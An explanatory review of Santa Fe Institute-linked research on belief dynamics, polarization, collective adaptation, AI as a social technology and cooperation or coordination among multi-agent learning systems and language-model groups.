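The first survey, in May 2022, asked 973 US participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk about the safety of genetically modified food. They gave their own views and their impressions of five people they knew, and said how much conflict they felt and how much consistency mattered to them. Felt personal and social dissonance were distinct but related. Each was associated mainly with the potential dissonance calculated for the same part of the network, with coefficients of 0.42 for personal and 0.55 for social, compared with 0.05 and 0.12 for the mismatched pairs.

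Other results agreed with the theory. Among people who valued consistency in their own views, average beliefs formed two peaks, one on each side. These people changed their beliefs less after reading a scientific report on the food's safety. People who wanted to agree with their friends saw their friends' beliefs as more similar to each other and to their own.

Dalege and colleagues compared six ways of calculating mismatch and favoured multiplication partly because it alone reproduced the two-peaked pattern in the survey data. Because they used this pattern to help choose the method, it can't fully count as a successful prediction.

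The second survey, later in 2022, compared people's beliefs about a friend's views with the friend's actual views. Each of 669 participants from a national US panel named a friend, who reported their own views on genetically modified food, flu vaccination and climate change. People who often discussed a topic with the friend judged the friend's view more accurately. They also held more extreme views, as did people who thought it important to know what the friend believed, though these effects were small.

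The theory's weakest result was for felt external dissonance. Under the theory, people who had misjudged their friends should have felt more uneasy about the discrepancy, but the coefficient was only 0.03 and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The single question per topic may have measured the feeling poorly, or people may not much mind having been wrong about a friend's opinion of genetically modified food. The concept is also unsettled. *Multi-topic belief formation through bifurcations over signed social networks* (2023) borrows the three-way division, but its simulated people can experience external dissonance even when they judge their neighbours correctly.

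Neither survey measured attention directly. Participants rated how much they agreed, for example, that having consistent beliefs about modified food was important to them. A person can consider consistency important without noticing contradictions in their own beliefs. Causation could also run the other way, since people whose views already fit together may take pride in that and therefore say that consistency matters to them. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to draw the attention of randomly chosen participants to a particular inconsistency and see whether their beliefs changed as predicted.

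People don't always say what they think. In the networks of beliefs theory, a friend's actual belief influences a person's impression of the friend, but the theory leaves out tactical choices about what to reveal. In 2025, Zimmaro and Olsson proposed a model that distinguishes personal, expressed and social beliefs. Expressed beliefs matter because friends can observe only what someone says or does. If everyone in an office privately dislikes a new policy but publicly praises it, each of them can report their colleagues' words correctly and still be wrong about what the colleagues believe.

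### When two communities split

To study polarization, Dalege and colleagues simulated 100 people in two clusters of 50. Any two people had a 40% chance of being connected if they were in the same cluster and a 1% chance if they were not. Everyone began with random beliefs. The researchers set each kind of attention to low (0.5) or high (2) and ran each of the eight combinations 100 times.

| Attention to social dissonance | Attention to external dissonance | Attention to personal dissonance | Usual result |
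|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate views, with little difference between clusters |
| Low | High | Low | Moderate views that differ between clusters |
| Low | Either | High | Extreme views on both sides within each cluster |
| High | Low | Either | Extreme views on both sides within each cluster |
| High | High | Either | Extreme consensus or two opposed clusters, about equally often |

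In the last row, people want to agree with their friends and also want to know what their friends really think. Each cluster therefore converges on one extreme, and small chance differences in the starting beliefs determine which one. The result is consensus if two clusters lean the same way and polarization if they lean opposite ways. According to the article's main text, this happens only if attention to personal dissonance is fairly low, but the detailed results in its appendix do not include that condition.

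A second simulation made the split more likely by pushing the two clusters in opposite directions, as living in the countryside or the city might do, while everyone's attention gradually increased. The clusters always polarized when they had few or no connections between them. With a 10% chance of connection they polarized about half the time, and with 35% they always reached consensus. Dalege and colleagues compare this with the United States, where interest in political campaigns has grown over several decades as ratings of candidates have become more extreme. The comparison is suggestive, but interest in campaigns is not the same as attention to disagreements with friends, and something else could have caused both trends.

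The simulations suggest that encouraging people to think independently would reduce both polarization and extreme consensus. They suggest that more contact between groups could also help, though it could just spread whichever view started with a slight majority. The effects of real contact are even less predictable. Dalege and colleagues cite research in which exposure to opposing views increased political polarization.

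In a simulation with a majority of 20 and a minority of 10, the minority won over the whole group only if the majority paid little attention to any kind of dissonance. A minority that cared strongly about its own consistency could at least resist the majority, but this left the group deeply split.

### Predicting who will change their mind

An earlier study, *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs* (Dalege and van der Does, 2022), analysed four surveys of the same 979 people, taken over about a month, on genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. Each time, participants reported 20 moral and social beliefs, including how many doctors, or how many of their family and friends, they thought considered the food or vaccines safe. Midway through, most participants read a message about safety based on reports from the US National Academies, while a control group read no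 message.

Dalege and van der Does estimated the ties between beliefs from correlations across the whole sample. They measured each person's dissonance by multiplying the gap between every two beliefs by the strength of their tie and adding up the results. People with more dissonance changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.24 during the session with the message and 0.13 over the following ten days or so. Weighting the gaps by the ties generally improved the predictions, which is some evidence that the structure of the belief network matters.

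These correlations mean that dissonance accounted for about 6% of the variation in belief change at first, and less than 2% later. The Santa Fe Institute's news release *Study* (2022) presented the method as a way to "accurately predict" whether someone will change their opinion, which is far too strong a claim for such small correlations.

The message had little effect, since the control group also became more accepting. On average, about 62% of participants moved towards the scientific consensus and 38% moved away from it. Dissonance predicted the size of a person's change better than its direction, which depended on their initial beliefs. Sceptics with a lot of dissonance tended to become more sceptical. A campaign aimed at people with conflicting beliefs could therefore make some of them more hostile to its message.

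Careless answers might explain part of the link between dissonance and change, but probably not all of it. Someone who ticks boxes at random will appear inconsistent and give different answers next time. Dissonance predicted overall change about as well in the control group as among those who read the message, which fits this explanation. But random answers would tend to bring sceptics back towards the middle, whereas sceptics with high dissonance moved further from it.

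### What the comparison with magnets leaves out

Two members of the team, Olsson and Galesic (2024), discuss the dangers of this kind of borrowing in *Analogies for modeling belief dynamics*, which reviews seven analogies that researchers use for changes in belief, including epidemics, evolution and magnetism. They call the useful insights from an analogy its "conceptual mileage" and the misleading assumptions its "conceptual baggage". For example, comparing beliefs to diseases suggested that people might be "immunized" against misinformation. But it also suggests that repeated exposure to a fact will spread belief in it, when such exposure sometimes makes people resist.

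Magnetism appeals to researchers as a model because its concepts correspond closely to psychological ones, but Olsson and Galesic warn that this can hide the differences. Atoms have no emotions or memories, and the models usually keep the ties between beliefs and between people fixed. In life, a woman who disagrees with her friend about vaccines may stop seeing the friend, or decide that the subject has nothing to do with their friendship. People may also adopt a view because those around them hold it, without feeling any dissonance. Olsson and Galesic add that researchers can become absorbed in solving an elegant model and lose sight of the problem it was meant to explain.

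Dalege and colleagues accept much of this about their own theory. They point out that scientists learn to live with some dissonance, since a clash with their moral values is not supposed to change their conclusions. They also acknowledge that many different models can produce consensus, polarization and radicalization. In "bounded confidence" models, for instance, people move towards each other's views only when the views are already close. These models produce separate camps without including attention or dissonance. A simulation that ends in two camps is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation of how they formed.

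Galesic recommends testing models based on different analogies against data and comparing them, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. The surveys go further in this direction than most work in the field, but they tested the networks of beliefs theory largely on its own. A harder test would compare how well several models predict the same people's later beliefs.

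### From collective intelligence to collective adaptation

A group can respond to a problem by changing its beliefs, but it may also change who talks to whom and how it reaches decisions, and these changes can create new problems. In *Beyond collective intelligence*, Galesic, Barkoczi and colleagues (2023) call this continuing mutual adjustment "collective adaptation".

"Beyond collective intelligence: Collective adaptation" divides the process into three parts, which are social integration strategies, the social environment (especially the network of contacts) and the structure of the problems. Social integration strategies are the ways people combine information from others, such as following the majority, averaging opinions or copying someone successful. A well-connected group does well on a simple problem with one clearly best answer, because the answer spreads quickly. On a complex problem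 with many tempting but inferior answers, a sparser network often does better because people explore for longer before they agree.

This makes it hard to say whether a group is intelligent in general. Galesic and colleagues imagine a society that has organised itself loosely to develop new technology. When another group attacks, the society needs a few leaders who can mobilise everyone fast. Later the climate changes, and it needs strong local cooperation and global coordination. Real societies face many problems at once, and a single intelligence score would hide the fact that an arrangement suited to one problem may hinder a society in solving another.

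The argument also bears on the "collective intelligence factor" that Woolley, Malone and colleagues found in teams. Teams that do well on one task often do well on others, but Galesic and colleagues propose that this correlation could come from habits and networks that have developed together rather than from a single underlying ability. Two teams could then get the same score for different reasons. The score might still help an employer choose a team for next week's task, but it would be less useful for predicting how the team would cope after its work changed.

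Path dependence means that a group's past affects which responses are open to it now. Two countries can respond differently to the same pandemic because one has a strong central government and the other leaves most decisions to local authorities. Neither can easily adopt the other's system during an emergency. Institutions can also outlast the problems they were designed for, and Galesic and colleagues mention the US Electoral College and the veto at the United Nations as possible examples.

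Collective myopia means that members of a group cannot readily see or reach a better arrangement because they are used to solving a different kind of problem. Things may also get worse before they reach it. Galesic and colleagues give the example of young democracies with a recent autocratic past, which may return to autocracy when the transition becomes difficult. Majority voting might serve such a country better in the long run, but its citizens have little experience making it work and know how the old system operated.

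So far, collective adaptation is more a way of organising research than a tested theory. The 2023 article is a review and contains no new data. Its central idea can also explain too much, because almost any failure can be redescribed as partial success at something else unless researchers say in advance which problems a group is trying to solve. For example, Galesic and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that a society that goes on damaging its environment may be balancing this problem against others, such as maintaining stability.

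In the Santa Fe Institute's 2023 news release *Conceptual framework for how societies adapt to change*, Galesic admits that social scientists have not been very useful on problems such as war and pandemics, and hopes that this approach will help. The review makes some testable claims. One is that early success can draw a team's members more tightly together, which then makes the team worse at complex tasks that need a variety of opinions. Researchers could test this by following teams for several years, recording who consults whom, and checking whether successful teams become more tightly connected and later struggle with such tasks.

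## How collective views of intelligence enter debates about AI

In August 2021, SFI held a three-day workshop on collective intelligence as part of Foundations of Intelligence, a project that tries to advance AI by studying intelligence across many disciplines. Biologists, computer scientists and social scientists gave nine talks. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarised the talks in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* and drew lessons for people who build groups of artificial agents.

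Collective intelligence research shows that more communication can make a group perform worse. James Marshall of the University of Sheffield described swarms of small robots that had to choose the best of several sites. The robots found it when each could exchange information only with robots it met, but were much less likely to do so when they could broadcast to the whole swarm. The biologist Anna Dornhaus gave an example from ants. In some species, a slightly stronger scent trail attracts nearly all the ants, so they end up at one food source. In others, the response is weaker and the ants spread out. Converging suits species that can drive off rivals, while weaker species need other food sources to turn to.

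Millhouse and colleagues also suggested that engineers could use evolutionary algorithms to design individual agents, and that they should think harder about the rules for how agents interact. Choosing those rules involves a value judgement about what counts as a good outcome. Melanie Mitchell presented Copycat, an early AI program that works as a collective. It solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes aabbcc, what does def become?" Many small agents look for groups of letters and for rules that might connect them. Their activity sets a "temperature" for the whole program, which controls how randomly they act. This loop resembles the one in Flack's theory of collective computation.

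Since then, researchers with ties to SFI have argued more broadly that AI is part of human culture, that it changes how people think together, and that understanding groups of AI agents requires a science of collectives.

### AI as a social technology

People are clever partly because they can draw on what others have learned, through language, books, markets and governments. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans place large AI models in the same category. The psychologist Gopnik (Santa Fe Institute, *Alison Gopnik*), the statistician Shalizi (university profile, *Cosma Shalizi*) and the sociologist Evans are external professors at SFI. Farrell, a political scientist, spoke about democracy at the 2021 workshop.

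Their main comparison is with markets and bureaucracies. A price sums up what many buyers and sellers know and want, so a shopper can act on it without understanding how the product was made. A census category does something similar for a government, and both leave out detail. A language model likewise condenses a huge body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, as well as the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025) adds that a technology is cultural if it changes how ideas pass between people, as writing and printing did.

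This view draws attention to what a summary leaves out and who gains from it. Farrell and Shalizi develop the point in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats language models as coarse-grainings and cites Flack's macaques as another example. In nineteenth-century Chicago, a national grain market needed broad grades of quality so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a better grade. They profited at the expense of farmers, who found it hard to fight a system that looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar contests over AI. For instance, if senior officials use a language model to assess their juniors, the juniors will write documents designed to influence its assessment.

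One objection is that a system can be capable, and dangerous, wherever its abilities came from. People also learn most of what they know from others, and they are still agents. But Farrell and colleagues also argue that people can perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals, whereas large models only generate text and images from patterns in their data. They concede that an artificial system could in principle acquire these human abilities, but in March 2025 they judged that all such systems were very far from doing so.

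That judgement now looks doubtful. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents learned their mathematics from human writing, but a new proof is more than a summary of old ones. Generations of mathematicians deserve part of the credit, but crediting them does not help anyone predict what such agents might do next, or how much damage they could cause if someone set them to break into computers.

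Calling AI a social technology does not imply that it is safe. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, that the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and that more than 30 million people starved. The comparison with markets and bureaucracies therefore supports worries about power and lost detail. Societies could face these problems and superintelligent agents at the same time, so the comparison is a poor reason to dismiss worries about such agents as a distraction.

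Evans has since helped explore a different possibility, that people and AI could merge. In biology, symbiogenesis is the combining of separate organisms into a new form of life, as when one simple cell took in another and complex cells evolved. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, Evans and three others organised a working group on the idea, held on 17–18 September 2026. Google, which employs two of the organisers, partly funded it. The group plans a position paper and is seeking money for research on "centaur" systems that combine human and machine intelligence.

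So far this is an analogy, and it is hard to reconcile with Evans's 2025 article, which denied that large models are agents. SFI's notice lists agency among the qualities that AI systems share with living things. Symbiosis in biology is also less reassuring than the word suggests. The bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone. In a similar merger with AI, people could be the partner that loses its independence.

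### What AI does to human groups

SFI's work on belief dynamics now also covers AI. Galesic, Will Tracy and Joshua Garland founded CounterBalance in 2020 as a quarterly seminar series on applied belief dynamics. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *CounterBalance*, in 2025 the project began to focus on how AI affects beliefs. In 2026 it turned to how civil institutions can moderate that effect, and it now aims to include people who build, deploy or fund open-source tools for such institutions.

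One concern is that if many people consult the same AI system, their errors could become more alike, even as each person's answers improve. The crowd formula from Page's lectures shows how this could happen. Suppose people estimate a quantity with independent errors, no bias and a variance of 900. An AI system gives them all the same estimate, also unbiased but with a variance of 100, and each person moves halfway towards it. For a group of n people, the expected squared error of the average changes from 900/n to 225/n + 25. The 25 comes from the AI's error, which everyone now partly shares, so adding people does not reduce it.

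| People in the group | Expected squared error without AI | Expected squared error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 250 |
| 3 | 300 | 100 |
| 27 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 9 | 27.3 |

The AI makes every individual much more accurate and also helps small groups. For a group of 100, it triples the error.

Real crowds are rarely so independent, however, because people read the same newspapers and share the same prejudices. If everyone in the group of 100 starts with a bias of 20, the expected squared error is 409 without the AI and about 127 with it. A loss of diversity therefore doesn't by itself show that AI makes a group less accurate. The effect depends largely on how the AI's errors compare with the ones people already share. Experiments need to measure the group's error and how closely its members' errors match, as well as individual accuracy.

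Farrell and colleagues think AI could either narrow or widen the range of views. Models tend to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, so they may pull people towards what is typical. But developers could build models with different perspectives and have them debate each other, which might expose people to ideas they would never have met otherwise.

The Brookings commentary on AI and collective intelligence suggests that software could track how quickly opinions converge in a meeting and step in if consensus comes too fast or too slowly. If, as Galesic and colleagues argue, the best pace depends on how complex the problem is, the software would also have to judge that complexity, which would be difficult. The commentary mentions early trials of AI as a "teammate" that transcribes and drafts while people talk, but gives no figures for how well those teams did.

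AI also complicates the study of beliefs, because a model that predicts a culture can change it. For example, a forecast that a new slang word will catch on may help the word spread. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) turns this into a "Heisenberg-like" principle, under which measuring a culture more precisely makes forecasts of its future less reliable. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a forecast doesn't change a culture if nobody sees it or acts on it.

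### Programs that learn to cooperate

AI agents also have to deal with one another. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers need to combine complexity science with multi-agent reinforcement learning to explain when learning agents will cooperate. Complexity science usually studies large numbers of simple individuals. Its models are easy to analyse, but much of the theory leaves out foresight, learning and changing surroundings. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and reward in a shared environment, includes all of these. But its simulations take a lot of computing power and are highly random, so researchers may see that programs cooperated without finding out why.

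Barfuss and colleagues propose to replace the simulations with equations for the average course of learning. An agent takes an action more often if it turned out better than expected:

Xₜ₊₁(s, a) = Xₜ(s, a) · exp(η δₜ(s, a)) / Zₜ(s)

Here X is the probability of choosing action a in state s, δ is how much better the action was than expected, η is the speed of learning, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time and η is 0.1. If δ is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, the probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to about 0.525.

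They illustrate the method with a two-player game. Both players do better if both contribute to a common good, but each gains in the short run by letting the other contribute. The game's world is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, each player who fails to contribute adds 0.1 to the chance of collapse in that round, making it 0.2 if neither contributes. After a collapse, both players lose 5 points every round. The chance of recovery is 0.01 per round, so the degraded state lasts 100 rounds on average.

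The outcome depends on the discount factor, which is the weight a player gives to a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. The players always end up defecting when it is below 0.7 and cooperating when it is above 0.85, whatever they did at first. In between, either outcome is stable, and their initial behaviour decides which one they reach. A collapse matters more to players who care more about the future, because its losses add up to 5/(1 − 0.99γ) in present value, where γ is the discount factor. That is about 16 points at 0.7 and 32 at 0.85. Cooperation doesn't require either player to punish or reward the other, which is encouraging because such arrangements are hard to maintain among large numbers of strangers.

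When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during learning, the two players switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When the researchers lowered it again, the players kept cooperating until about 0.7. Between these values, at 0.75 for example, the same players could be cooperating or defecting, depending on their past. This is a simple case of the path dependence that Galesic and colleagues describe in societies.

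Learning can also look finished when it isn't. Two runs that began almost identically seemed to settle after about 180 steps. They stayed there for over 200 more before heading to opposite outcomes, a split that a researcher who stopped at step 300 would have missed.

This game is an illustration, and Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for such effects in large systems remain an open question. Readers should also be cautious because the equations average away the randomness in real learning programs, and the paper cites a finding that this randomness greatly helps the programs cooperate.

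### When are many agents a group?

Running several agents at once does not guarantee that they work together. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of ten agents that all used GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. Each agent named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's numbers and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They needed to react differently from one another, because if all ten raised their numbers equally after hearing "too low", they could overshoot, all come down again and repeat this indefinitely.

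Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules. The second added an invented identity for each agent, with an age, an occupation and personal values. The third also told agents to think about what other agents might do. The agents' current guesses reliably helped to predict the group's next error only under the third set, which Riedl takes as a sign that these groups were acting as units. Agents in these groups also settled into more distinct roles.

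Yet these groups did not solve the task significantly more often than the others. The statistical evidence is also uneven. On one of Riedl's tests for group-level structure, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce. The positive result came from pooling all the groups. Riedl did not set out to show that a group beats a single agent. One agent working alone could name the total and keep halving the range. In preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

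Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*. They would divide a group's performance by the best that one agent could achieve with the same total resources, such as computing. A ratio above 1 shows a gain from collaboration. If ten agents solve 60 of 100 problems, and one agent with ten times its usual resources also solves 60 by making repeated attempts, the ratio is 1 and there is no gain from collaboration.

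The number of agents and hours behind the Navier–Stokes result cannot show whether the agents divided the work or made independent attempts. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years. If each agent had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed, even if the agents never communicated.

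It also doesn't matter much here whether the agents were copies of one model. Millhouse and colleagues define collective intelligence by two conditions: the parts must have some agency or ability to react to their surroundings, and this must be central to the intelligence of the whole. The parts don't have to differ. The cells in a body share a genome but do different jobs, and copies of a model can differ in their tasks and in what they have read. Ten thousand copies would be a collective in this sense if they divided up the problem and built on one another's partial results, but not if each attempted it separately.

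Copies of an AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their answers may remove little of the error. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and one correct proof is enough. On a question with no such check, such as whether a new policy will work, agreement among thousands of copies may be little better evidence than a single copy's answer.
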